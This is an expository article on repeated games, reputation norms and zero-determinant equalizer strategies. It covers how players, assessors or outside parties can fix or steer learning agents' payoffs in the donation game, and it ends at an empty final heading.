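# Steering Learning Agents with Reputation-Based Rewards and Fixed Payoffs

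## Repeated games, reputation and learning agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game the players act many times, so one action can change how others act later. Much of the research on repeated games is about how cooperation can survive among players who each pursue their own payoff. Some newer research is about how far an outside party, such as a platform or a regulator, can control what the players earn or do.

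### The donation game

In the simplest game in this field, a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Paying counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. The recipient makes no decision. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses b = 3 and c = 1 as an example. If the donor cooperates, the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so the pair gains 2 overall.

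Often both players act as donors to each other simultaneously. This gives four possible payoffs, which game theorists label R, S, T and P. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defect | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. Either way, the defector saves the cost of cooperating, so a self-interested player defects in a single round. The partner can reason the same way, and then both earn 0 when each could have earned 2.

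A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition stops the players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game is a special case in which R + P = S + T. My cooperation lowers my payoff by 1 and raises yours by 3, whatever you do. This makes the algebra much easier, but it is also a reason for caution, since Hübner and colleagues point out that donation games are a vanishingly small subset of all prisoner's dilemmas. Other payoff orderings give other dilemmas. In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, but each player has to trust the other to cooperate. In the hawk-dove game (T > R > S > P), each player wants to defect while the other gives way.

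### Playing again

Repeating a game changes the players' incentives. Models of repeated games usually have no known last round, because players would have no reason to cooperate in it. Instead, another round follows each one with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts language-model agents into social dilemmas, the agents are told that this probability is 80 percent, which gives an average of five rounds.

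A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other player did last. Defecting once against such a partner gains 1 now and forfeits 3 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when the chance that the same two players meet again exceeds 1/3, or c/b in general. In a large population, the game may go on for a long time while any given pair almost never meets twice, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter defection.

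### Reputation

When players have reputations, one who refuses to help a stranger may later be refused help by another stranger who has heard about it. Biologists and game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, only the player who suffered the defection responds to it.

A model of reputation needs two rules. The assessment rule turns a donor's observed action into a reputation, usually "good" or "bad". The action rule determines whether a donor cooperates, given the reputations involved. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) call these two rules together a social norm in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. The most common action rule is the discriminator's, which is to help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one.

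Assessment rules differ in how much they take into account. A first-order rule looks only at what the donor did. A second-order rule also looks at the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the reputation the donor had beforehand. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, set out four well-known rules, of which only Image Scoring is first-order:

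| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The last column shows the problem with Image Scoring. A discriminator should refuse bad recipients, but under Image Scoring every refusal damages the discriminator's own reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes the norm unstable, which is why later researchers looked for rules that separate justified from unjustified refusals. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the third-order norms with two reputations and found eight that sustain cooperation. These are now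 known as the leading eight and include Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

All of this gets harder once players make mistakes. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, distinguish three types. In a behavioural error, also called an implementation error, the donor does the wrong thing, for instance failing to help despite meaning to. In a perception error, the observer mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse. In an assessment error, the observer sees the action correctly but records the wrong reputation. The last two are easy to confuse, but they can have different effects. If an observer's rule is to approve of every action, a perception error doesn't change the reputation they record, but an assessment error does.

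Errors do more damage when reputations are private, because one mistaken judgment can lead to further disagreements. When reputations are public, everyone shares the same view of each player, even if it is mistaken. Suppose reputations are private and Alice thinks Bob is good, but Charlie mistakenly thinks he is bad. If Alice helps Bob, Stern Judging requires Charlie to judge her as bad too, for helping a bad recipient, so the disagreement spreads from Bob to Alice. Schmid and colleagues simulated 90 players, a third of whom followed one of the leading eight norms while the rest always cooperated or always defected. With a perception error rate of 5 percent, the norm-followers came to regard one another as bad 11.6 percent of the time, more than twice the error rate.

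Murase and Hilbe measure agreement between observers as the probability that Charlie thinks Bob is good, given that Alice does. This probability is always 1 when reputations are public. When opinions are independent, knowing Alice's view does not help predict Charlie's. This difference in agreement largely explains why, in older studies, Stern Judging often performed best in models with public opinions but very badly in most models with private ones.

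### Equilibrium and stability

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Everyone defecting in the one-round donation game is an example. The definition still allows a player to have other strategies that earn exactly the same, which is a weakness when the population changes over time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose strategy 1, and 1 each otherwise. If a whole population plays strategy 2, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a mutant (a rare player whose strategy differs from the rest of the population's) who plays strategy 1 also gets 1, so selection doesn't eliminate it. If a second such mutant appears and the two meet, they get 2 each, and strategy 1 can then take over.

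Evolutionary stability is meant to exclude this. Glynatsi and colleagues use a strict version, in which every rare mutant must earn less than the residents. An equalizer is a strategy or norm that gives a deviating player the same payoff whatever that player does. It satisfies the Nash condition because nobody gains by deviating, but it is not strictly stable because nobody loses by deviating either, so mutants can drift in.

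The biologist John Maynard Smith's original definition of evolutionary stability lets a mutant do as well against the resident strategy as the residents do, provided the residents do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. In the hawk-dove game, one mixture of the two actions meets this definition and resists invasion even though it leaves every deviator indifferent. A strategy can therefore be stable under this definition when deviators are indifferent, but its protection has to come from something other than the deviator's payoff against the residents.

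For norms that do punish deviation, errors raise the price of stability. Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition for Stern Judging under public reputations:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]

Here μ is the rate of assessment errors, μₑ is the rate at which intended cooperation fails, and ε is the rate at which observers mistake defection for cooperation. With no errors, b only has to exceed c. With all three rates at 10 percent, b has to exceed about 1.54 times c, so b = 3 and c = 1 easily meet the condition. As μ approaches one half, assessments become random and no benefit is large enough.

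### How agents change their policies

Stability tests check whether a player would gain by deviating, but not how the player would come to do so. How this happens matters a great deal to an outside party, because different agents react to the same incentives in different ways.

An agent with a fixed strategy cooperates or defects as programmed, however low its payoff. At the other extreme, a best-responder works out what the other agents are doing and switches to whichever strategy has the highest payoff against them, so even a tiny difference in payoff can completely change its behaviour.

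Policy-gradient learners move in small steps. Such an agent holds a probability x of cooperating, tries both actions, and shifts x towards whichever has been paying better. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, write the average motion as

dx/dt = 2α x²(1 − x)² ΔG

where α is the learning rate and ΔG is how much more the agent expects to earn over an episode from cooperating than from defecting. The sign of ΔG sets the direction. The factor x²(1 − x)² shrinks towards zero at both ends, so an agent that is already nearly certain of its action learns very slowly. Their game is the donation game with c added to every payoff, which changes no incentive. Their agents have no memory and therefore cannot retaliate, so when they meet partners at random, cooperating simply costs c every round. ΔG is negative, and Russell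 and colleagues prove that the whole population converges to defection.

Changing how agents are paired can alter this. If pairs stay together only after both have cooperated, cooperators tend to keep cooperative partners. In a two-round episode, ΔG is then b times the variance of cooperation rates in the population, minus 2c. Cooperation rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. At b = 3 and c = 1, ΔG is therefore still negative, though longer episodes help.

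An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by its partner. If an agent plays 100 rounds of the donation game, cooperating in 50 while its partner cooperates in 60, it earns 60 × 3 − 50 = 130 points. Defecting throughout would have earned 180, so its regret is 50, or half a point per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as play continues. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) assumes nothing else about its agents, which is attractive because many quite different algorithms qualify. But the usual regret calculation holds the partner's actions fixed, and a Tit-for-Tat partner would not have kept cooperating with an agent that always defected. An agent can therefore have no regret in this sense and still miss the gains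 from lasting cooperation.

Selection can also change behaviour without any individual learning. Strategies that earn more than the population average become more common, and the rest become rarer. The replicator dynamics are the standard equations for this process. In the donation game, when half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.5 on average and defectors earn 1.5. If everyone also has a baseline fitness of 4, the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 45 percent in one generation and keeps falling after that.

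These categories overlap. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), which applies the selection equations to training neural networks, notes that continuous-time replicator dynamics is also a no-regret procedure.

### What an outside party can do

One of three distinct powers an outside party might hold is the power to judge. Schmid and colleagues describe public reputation as though a central authority assigned each donor's new standing and everybody adopted it. Most modellers use this authority only to keep opinions identical, but a rating platform comes fairly close to being one. A judge moves no money and depends entirely on players who act on its verdicts. It is powerless in a population that always defects, because a good reputation brings no benefit there.

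A party that can pay players does not need anyone else's cooperation to steer them. Zhang and colleagues study a mediator that watches the play and, within a limited budget, adds payments to what the players earn from the game. In some versions, the mediator also recommends actions.

The outside party's remaining power is to play the game through a participant it controls. For example, a company might run one trading program among many. This participant can only make moves the game allows. In the donation game, it can give its partner 3 or nothing each round, so anything it achieves must come from how its gifts depend on past rounds.

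With any of these powers, fixing an agent's payoff is a different aim from steering its behaviour. Consider a subsidy on cooperation in the one-round donation game. If the subsidy is exactly 1, the agent's own choice doesn't affect its earnings, and it gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects. A subsidy of 1.2 makes cooperation better by 0.2 whatever the partner does, while 0.8 makes defection better by the same amount. Steering requires a payoff gap that favours the chosen action and lasts long enough for the agent to learn it. Fixing the payoff requires the gap to be zero, and fixing it completely would also require removing the partner's influence.

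Reputation can produce the same three cases. Murase and Hilbe show that when opinions are independent, a lone deviator's payoff changes linearly with how often it cooperates. If the payoff rises with cooperation, the deviator does best by always cooperating, and if it falls, by always defecting. If the payoff stays constant, any behaviour does equally well.

An agent's behavior can still change when the line is flat. A best-responder may pick any action, and a no-regret learner can do so without regret. A policy-gradient learner also keeps changing its policy because it learns from samples. In the random version of the model by Russell and colleagues, chance variation in the actions and partners an agent draws keeps shifting its policy even when ΔG is zero.

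## One player fixing another's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can make the other player's long-run payoff constant, without a judge or a paymaster, by choosing the right probability of cooperating after each outcome. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) proved this in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* and named such strategies equalizers. Press and Dyson (2012) derived them again by a different method, as part of a larger family of strategies, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Below, the enforcer is the player who uses an equalizer and the opponent is the other player.

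### Two rules that fix a payoff

Suppose two players play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 for infinitely many rounds, both acting as donors in every round. The enforcer always cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, and cooperates with probability 2/3 after the opponent has defected. This strategy is Generous Tit-for-Tat, a version of Tit-for-Tat that forgives some defections, and it gives every opponent an average of 2 per round. If the enforcer lowers the two probabilities from 1 and 2/3 to 2/3 and 1/3, every opponent averages 1 instead.

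The two simplest opponents make this easy to check:

| Enforcer cooperates after cooperation / defection | Opponent | Share of rounds in which the enforcer cooperates | Opponent earns | Enforcer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2/3 | always cooperates | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 1 / 2/3 | always defects | 2/3 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | −2/3 |
| 2/3 / 1/3 | always cooperates | 2/3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 2/3 = 7/3 |
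| 2/3 / 1/3 | always defects | 1/3 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | −1/3 |

Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 but raises the enforcer's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1/3. The enforcer's cooperation gives the opponent 3, so this increase is worth 1 on average. The loss and gain cancel, and the opponent gets the same payoff whatever it does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives the general condition for rules that respond only to the opponent's last move. The enforcer's probability of cooperating must be higher after cooperation than after defection by c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. The imposed payoff is then b times the probability of cooperating after a defection, because that is what an opponent who always defects receives.

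An enforcer playing Generous Tit-for-Tat earns (8/3)x − 2/3 per round, where x is the fraction of rounds in which the opponent cooperates, so it loses whenever x is below a quarter. The enforcer earns 8/3 more per round if the opponent always cooperates than if it always defects, while the opponent earns the same either way. An outside party that works through a participant in the game can therefore guarantee what someone else earns, but it has to be ready to cover the participant's losses.

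### Why the rule works against every opponent

An equalizer has a simple recipe. Start from 1 if the enforcer cooperated in the last round and from 0 if it defected. Then add a fixed fraction a of the amount by which the opponent's last payoff fell short of the target π. The result is the probability of cooperating next. With π = 2 and a = 1/3, the recipe gives Generous Tit-for-Tat:

| Last round (enforcer, opponent) | Opponent earned | Shortfall from 2 | Starting point | Probability of cooperating next |
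|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cooperate, defect | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |
| defect, cooperate | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| defect, defect | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |

Now write Cₙ for the overall probability that the enforcer cooperates in round n, and Aₙ for the opponent's expected payoff in that round. Averaging the recipe over the four possible outcomes gives

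Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ + a(π − Aₙ)

Add these equations up for rounds 1 to N. Every C in the middle cancels, which leaves

a[Nπ − (A₁ + … + A_N)] = C_N₊₁ − C₁

The right-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. The opponent's expected total is therefore always within 1/a of Nπ, which is 3 points in the example. After 300 rounds, its expected average per round is within 0.01 of 2. The actual total in a particular game can still differ from Nπ by more than this, since the bound applies to expected payoffs.

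This argument makes no assumption about the opponent's strategy. The sum is the same whether the opponent remembers the whole game, chooses at random, or switches plans every few rounds. Press and Dyson prove separately that a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage here.

The long-run frequencies of the four outcomes need not converge, though some earlier results on the larger family assumed that they do. For example, if an opponent alternates between runs of cooperation and runs of defection, each three times as long as the one before, the frequencies never settle. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) removed the assumption and proved a constant bound on the total deviation for every strategy in the family. The 1997 proof essentially contains this bound already for equalizers, so Ueda's result is new mostly for the other strategies.

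### The derivation with determinants

Press and Dyson started with two players who each remember only the previous round. The enforcer's strategy is four probabilities of cooperating, p₁ to p₄, one for each outcome of that round, in the order of the table above. The opponent's strategy is also four probabilities. These eight probabilities determine how likely each outcome is to follow any given outcome, which gives a 4 × 4 matrix M. In the long run, the frequencies of the outcomes form a vector v that M leaves unchanged, so v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix.

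To find an average payoff, multiply each outcome's frequency by its payoff and add. Using Cramer's rule, a standard method for solving linear equations, Press and Dyson wrote any such weighted sum as the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix, up to a scaling factor. The payoffs fill the last column. After a harmless rearrangement, another column reads

(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄)

and the enforcer alone controls it. These are the adjustments from the recipe: the probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if the enforcer has just cooperated.

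A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are equal. So suppose the enforcer wants the two long-run payoffs, s_X for itself and s_Y for the opponent, to satisfy

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0

The enforcer puts the same combination of one-round payoffs into its own column, outcome by outcome. Because the two columns match, the determinant is zero and the relation holds whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies. Equalizers are the special case α = 0, where the enforcer's own payoff drops out of the relation and s_Y is fixed at −γ/β. Hilbe and colleagues later showed that determinants are unnecessary. The cancelling sum proves the result for any adjustment that is a fixed combination of the two payoffs plus a constant, provided the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

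### Which payoffs a player can impose

In the example, an opponent who always defects earns between 0 and 3, and one who always cooperates earns between −1 and 2, depending on how often the enforcer cooperates. A fixed payoff has to lie in both ranges, so it must be between 0 and 2. In any prisoner's dilemma, the limits are P and R, the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and Press and Dyson prove that the enforcer can impose any payoff from P to R. For instance, to hold every opponent to 0, the enforcer cooperates with probability 1/3 after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects.

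The same test shows why players can't fix their own payoffs. The enforcer can get at most 0 against an unconditional defector, but gets at least 2 against an unconditional cooperator, even if it cooperates every time, so no single payoff is possible against both. The only formal solution is to repeat one's own first move forever, which doesn't fix one's payoff.

Outside the donation game, an enforcer must also account for its own last move. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which much of this literature uses, one equalizer that gives every opponent a payoff of 3 always cooperates after the opponent has cooperated. After the opponent has defected, it cooperates with probability 1/3 if it cooperated itself and 2/3 if it also defected. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, show that rules based only on the opponent's last move can be zero-determinant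 only if R + P = S + T. Generous Tit-for-Tat is therefore an equalizer in the donation game partly because that game's payoffs satisfy this condition.

Two players who both use equalizers are in a weak Nash equilibrium, since neither gains nor loses by switching alone. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that if both switch, they will probably no longer be in equilibrium.

An enforcer can also use its control of the opponent's payoff to steer the opponent's behaviour. Press and Dyson suggest that it could base the target payoff on some property of the opponent's last 1,000 moves, raising the target when the property is present and lowering it when it is absent. This would artificially reward whatever behaviour the enforcer had chosen. The enforcer has to change the target slowly, because it can learn what the opponent is doing only from averages over many rounds. The payoff is then fixed only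 in the short run, and over longer periods it depends on the opponent's behaviour.

### Extortionate and generous strategies

Other zero-determinant strategies leave the opponent a reason to cooperate from the start. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, write the relation between the payoffs as

s_X − κ = χ(s_Y − κ)

where κ is a baseline payoff and χ is the ratio between the two players' distances from it. A strategy is extortionate if κ = P and χ > 1. The enforcer's gain over mutual defection is then χ times the opponent's. It is generous if κ = R and χ > 1, in which case the enforcer takes χ times the opponent's loss relative to mutual cooperation. If χ = 1, the two players earn the same, as they do when one of them plays Tit-for-Tat.

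With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, the strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move compare as follows:

| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation / defection | Cooperator earns (enforcer earns) | Defector earns (enforcer earns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 0.6 / 0 | 0.8 (2.4) | 0 (0) |
| Generous | 1 / 0.4 | 2 (2) | 1.2 (−0.4) |
| Equalizer at 2 | 1 / 2/3 | 2 (2) | 2 (−2/3) |

An opponent gains 0.8 per round by switching from constant defection to constant cooperation against either the extortionate or the generous strategy, but gains nothing by doing so against the equalizer. The incentive shrinks towards zero as χ rises, and Chen and colleagues describe equalizers as the limit where χ becomes infinite.

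The control also works on people. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, computer players using extortionate and generous strategies enforced the intended relation on human subjects.

### Games that may end and observations that may be wrong

Real games end, and players misread each other. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, worked out how much of either an equalizer can tolerate. Let δ be the continuation probability and η the probability that a player misreads the other's last action. For the donation game, their condition for an equalizer to exist simplifies to

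δ(1 − 2η) ≥ c/b

An opponent who cooperates gives up c now. The enforcer can respond only if there is another round, and misreadings shrink the difference between how it treats cooperation and defection. Even an enforcer who always rewards apparent cooperation and never rewards apparent defection can make a difference of only δ(1 − 2η)b to the opponent's payoff. If that is less than c, the opponent does better by defecting.

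With b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, an equalizer exists only if the game continues with a probability of at least 1/3. This threshold rises to 0.42 at an error rate of 10 percent and 0.83 at 30 percent. Above an error rate of 1/3, no equalizer exists, even in an endless game. These figures assume that the expected payoffs per round stay the same as the error rate changes.

Errors also narrow the range of payoffs that the enforcer can impose. With 10 percent errors, the range is 0.125 to 1.875, and with 30 percent it is 0.75 to 1.25. To give every opponent the full 2, the enforcer would have to cooperate always with a constant cooperator but not always with a constant defector, and an enforcer who sometimes mistakes one for the other can't do both. Strategies that link the two payoffs with a positive χ have to meet the same thresholds, and errors restrict them further. With any errors, the baseline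 κ has to lie strictly between P and R, so no strategy can be exactly extortionate or exactly generous. Exact equality also becomes impossible. With 10 percent errors in an endless game, the smallest available positive χ is 1.57.

A finite horizon without errors is easier to handle, although the first move now matters. Suppose δ is 0.8, so the game lasts five rounds on average. To impose a payoff of 2, the enforcer cooperates in the first round, always cooperates after cooperation, and forgives 7/12 of defections, compared with 2/3 in the endless game. An unconditional defector then gets 3 in the first round and an average of 7/4 in each later round. With four later rounds expected, that comes to 10 points over five rounds, or 2 per round, the same as an unconditional cooperator gets.

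### Whether such strategies survive evolution

Soon after Press and Dyson's result, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze raised the main objection in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2013). They considered a population in which strategies spread according to how much they earn. An equalizer gives every partner the same payoff, including other players who use the same equalizer, so playing against one gives neither side an advantage. Which strategy spreads therefore depends on whether equalizer players earn more from their rivals than the rivals earn from each other.

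Generous Tit-for-Tat fails even Maynard Smith's weaker test of stability. If a population playing it in the running example includes a few unconditional defectors, both types get 2 from each Generous Tit-for-Tat player they meet. But when they meet a defector, Generous Tit-for-Tat players get −2/3 and defectors get 0. The defectors therefore always earn slightly more on average and keep spreading.

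Adami and Hintze used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an equalizer that fixes every opponent's average payoff at 2. One opponent was Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. When the two meet, the equalizer earns about 2.45 and Pavlov earns 2. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each when they play each other, so Pavlov drives the equalizer to extinction even when Pavlov starts as only a tenth of the population.

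Mutation is a further problem because a small random change to an equalizer usually produces a strategy that isn't one. In simulations with 1,024 players, populations that started with the equalizer evolved other strategies within about 500 generations. Extortioners do even worse against each other, since each holds the other to the payoff from mutual defection.

Adami and Hintze found that letting equalizer players recognise and cooperate with each other enabled them to beat unconditional defectors from a starting share of just over 20 percent. When the defectors could also recognise their own kind, the required share rose to 69 percent.

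The reply came from work on generous strategies. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for strategies that selection would never favour replacing once the whole population used them. Assuming weak selection, they found that some zero-determinant strategies qualify, and all of them are generous. In a population of N players, χ has to be above 1 and no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is close to 2 when N is large. (Stewart and Plotkin use the inverse of χ.)

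They also ran simulations with b = 3 and c = 1. When populations of 100 began as extortioners and could move only among zero-determinant strategies, they evolved towards generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

This defends the family well, but the defense doesn't extend to equalizers. Among rules that respond only to the opponent's last move, a robust one can forgive at most about 28 percent of defections in a population of 100 players. Generous Tit-for-Tat forgives 67 percent, and Stewart and Plotkin class it as not robust. The strategies that last still reduce a defector's payoff. Chen and colleagues reach a compatible result for populations of zero-determinant players whose strategies change in small steps. Selection doesn't push an equalizer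 in any direction, and only some equalizers are stable when the population drifts slightly away from them.

How much this matters to an outside party depends on whether its participant has to compete for survival. A company can keep running a trading program that earns less than its rivals if controlling the rivals' payoffs is worth the loss. Hilbe and colleagues found that selection favoured neither equalizers nor extortioners within a single population of more than about ten players. They also modelled a case similar to the company's, with two separate populations, hosts and the organisms living inside them. When the hosts evolved much more slowly than their partners, the hosts came to use extortionate strategies and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average.

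## Reputation rules that give every deviator the same payoff

An equalizer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma works because the enforcer keeps meeting the same opponent. In a large population, a shared rating can replace those repeated meetings because it stays with a player from one partner to the next. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which norms are equalizers.

Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, model an infinite population playing the donation game. Each round pairs two players at random, one as donor and one as recipient, and only the donor gets a new reputation. Reputations are public and either good or bad. The residents share one action rule, and a rare mutant follows another. The mutant is still judged by the residents' assessment rule because, as they point out, rare mutants have no influence on how the population assigns reputations. The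 mathematics would be the same if an outside assessor assigned them.

### What a good reputation is worth

The value of a good reputation, Δv, is the difference in total future payoff between two players who follow the same norm, one who currently has a good reputation and one who has a bad one. Both totals grow without limit, but the difference settles at a finite number because new judgements eventually remove the effect of the initial reputations.

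The calculation is short if the residents are discriminators and the assessment rule ignores the donor's previous reputation, as first- and second-order rules do. In the next round each of our two players is the recipient with probability 1/2. The good one then receives b, the bad one receives nothing, and both keep their reputations, so the difference from that point on is Δv again. Otherwise each is the donor. A discriminator looks only at the recipient, so both make the same choice and have the same chance of a good reputation afterwards, and the head start is gone. Therefore

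Δv = ½(b + Δv) + ½ × 0

which gives Δv = b. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, makes the same argument in words. On average a player has one turn as recipient before the next turn as donor, when a fresh judgement replaces the old one. A good reputation is worth one act of help, or 3 points when b = 3.

For third-order norms, Glynatsi and colleagues derive a more general formula:

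Δv = (b × extra help received − c × extra help given) / (1 − persistence)

The first two quantities compare how often good and bad players receive help and how often they give it. Persistence is how much more likely a good donor is than a bad one to have a good reputation after the next donation. The harder it is to recover from a bad reputation, the more a good one is worth. For example, under a norm called Staying, donors who meet a bad recipient keep their current reputation. If assessors misjudge 10 percent of the time and there are no other errors, this rule raises Δv to about 1.10b.

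### When following a norm pays strictly

A donor who cooperates pays c now and changes the chance of a good reputation. Write R(X, Y, C) for the probability that a donor with reputation X gets a good reputation after cooperating with a recipient whose reputation is Y, and R(X, Y, D) for the same probability after defecting. Both include assessment errors. Theorem 1 of Glynatsi and colleagues states that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if, for all four combinations of X and Y,

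[R(X, Y, C) − R(X, Y, D)] Δv > c where the norm prescribes cooperation, and

[R(X, Y, C) − R(X, Y, D)] Δv < c where it prescribes defection.

The left-hand side is what a donor gains in reputation by cooperating. Here is that gain for discriminators under the four well-known assessment rules, with b = 3, c = 1 and errors so rare that they can be ignored:

| Assessment rule | Gain from helping a good recipient (must exceed 1) | Gain from helping a bad recipient (must be below 1) | Stable |
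|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 3 | 3 | no |
| Simple Standing | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Stern Judging | 3 | −3 | yes |
| Shunning | 3 | 0 | yes |

Image Scoring fails because it also rewards helping bad recipients. Shunning passes, but under it a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not they help, so mistakes spread. Murase calculates that people under such a norm cooperate only half the time. A population that always defects also passes, because Δv is 0 there.

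The leading eight are stable norms under which cooperation also approaches 100 percent as errors become rare. What they have in common fits in a small table:

| Donor and recipient | Donor should | Reputation after cooperating | Reputation after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | cooperate | good | bad |
| good, bad | defect | either | good |
| bad, good | cooperate | good | bad |
| bad, bad | depends on the last two entries | either | either |

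Three entries can take either value, which gives eight norms. Murase and Hilbe describe what the norms share as four principles: good players keep their standing by helping each other, players who refuse to help a good recipient lose it, refusing to help a bad recipient does not harm a good player's standing, and a bad player can recover by helping a good one. When errors are rare, all eight norms are stable whenever b exceeds c.

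Murase and Hilbe also found a weaker group, the secondary sixteen, in which a bad donor is supposed to defect against a good recipient and regains a good reputation by doing so. Good donors give up c in situations where bad donors give up nothing, so Δv drops to b − c. Since Δv still has to exceed c, these norms need b > 2c. If judgements are deterministic and only donors are judged, the two groups contain every norm that is both stable and fully cooperative.

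When errors occur, the leading eight differ in the b/c they need. With only assessment errors, at a rate of 10 percent, Simple Standing and Stern Judging need b/c above 1.25, while Staying needs only about 1.14. Glynatsi and colleagues note that Stern Judging has often won evolutionary simulations even though its threshold is the same as Simple Standing's. They suggest this is because mutants lose more, on average, by deviating from Stern Judging.

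### Removing the incentive

An equalizer norm replaces both inequalities with an equality. For all four combinations of reputations,

[R(X, Y, C) − R(X, Y, D)] Δv = c

so cooperating must raise the donor's chance of a good reputation by exactly c/Δv. Under a first- or second-order rule with discriminating residents, that is c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, an assessor could give a good reputation to every donor who cooperates and to two thirds of those who defect. Cooperating then costs 1 and adds 1/3 to the chance of receiving 3. These are the same probabilities that Generous Tit-for-Tat uses in the repeated game, except that a stranger now pays the reward.

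Errors shrink the difference, so the assessor must aim for a larger one. If a fraction μ of judgements are reversed, the intended difference must be c/[(1 − 2μ)b]. The denominator gains another factor if donors sometimes fail to cooperate when they mean to, and another if defections are sometimes mistaken for cooperation. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so an equalizer exists only if b/c is at least the threshold above which Stern Judging is stable.

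The first norm of this kind came from Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*. Their model has a finite population of n players. Both players in a pair act as donors, and every player keeps a separate opinion of everyone else. They looked for a cooperative equilibrium in which players judge others only by what they did, and found exactly one, which they named Generous Scoring. It always assigns a good reputation after cooperation, and after defection it does so with probability

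q = 1 − [1 + (n − 2)δ] / [1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)] × c/(δb)

where δ is the probability that two players who have just met will meet again, and ε is the probability that an onlooker misreads an action. As n grows, δ cancels and the formula approaches 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b], which has the same form as the version in Glynatsi and colleagues. In a large population it makes no difference whether the same two players ever meet again.

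When b = 3 and c = 1, Generous Tit-for-Tat requires δ to be at least 1/3, while Generous Scoring requires only 1/99 with 50 players and no errors.

Generous Scoring also avoids the fault in Image Scoring, using no more information. A donor who refuses a bad recipient still risks a bad reputation, but the expected loss exactly equals the cost the donor saves. Schmid and colleagues prove that no mutant can do better against it, even one that remembers everything and uses that information in any way. The leading eight were found by searching a fixed class of norms, and such searches don't rule out that a more complicated mutant could succeed.

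### Two norms and the payoffs they impose

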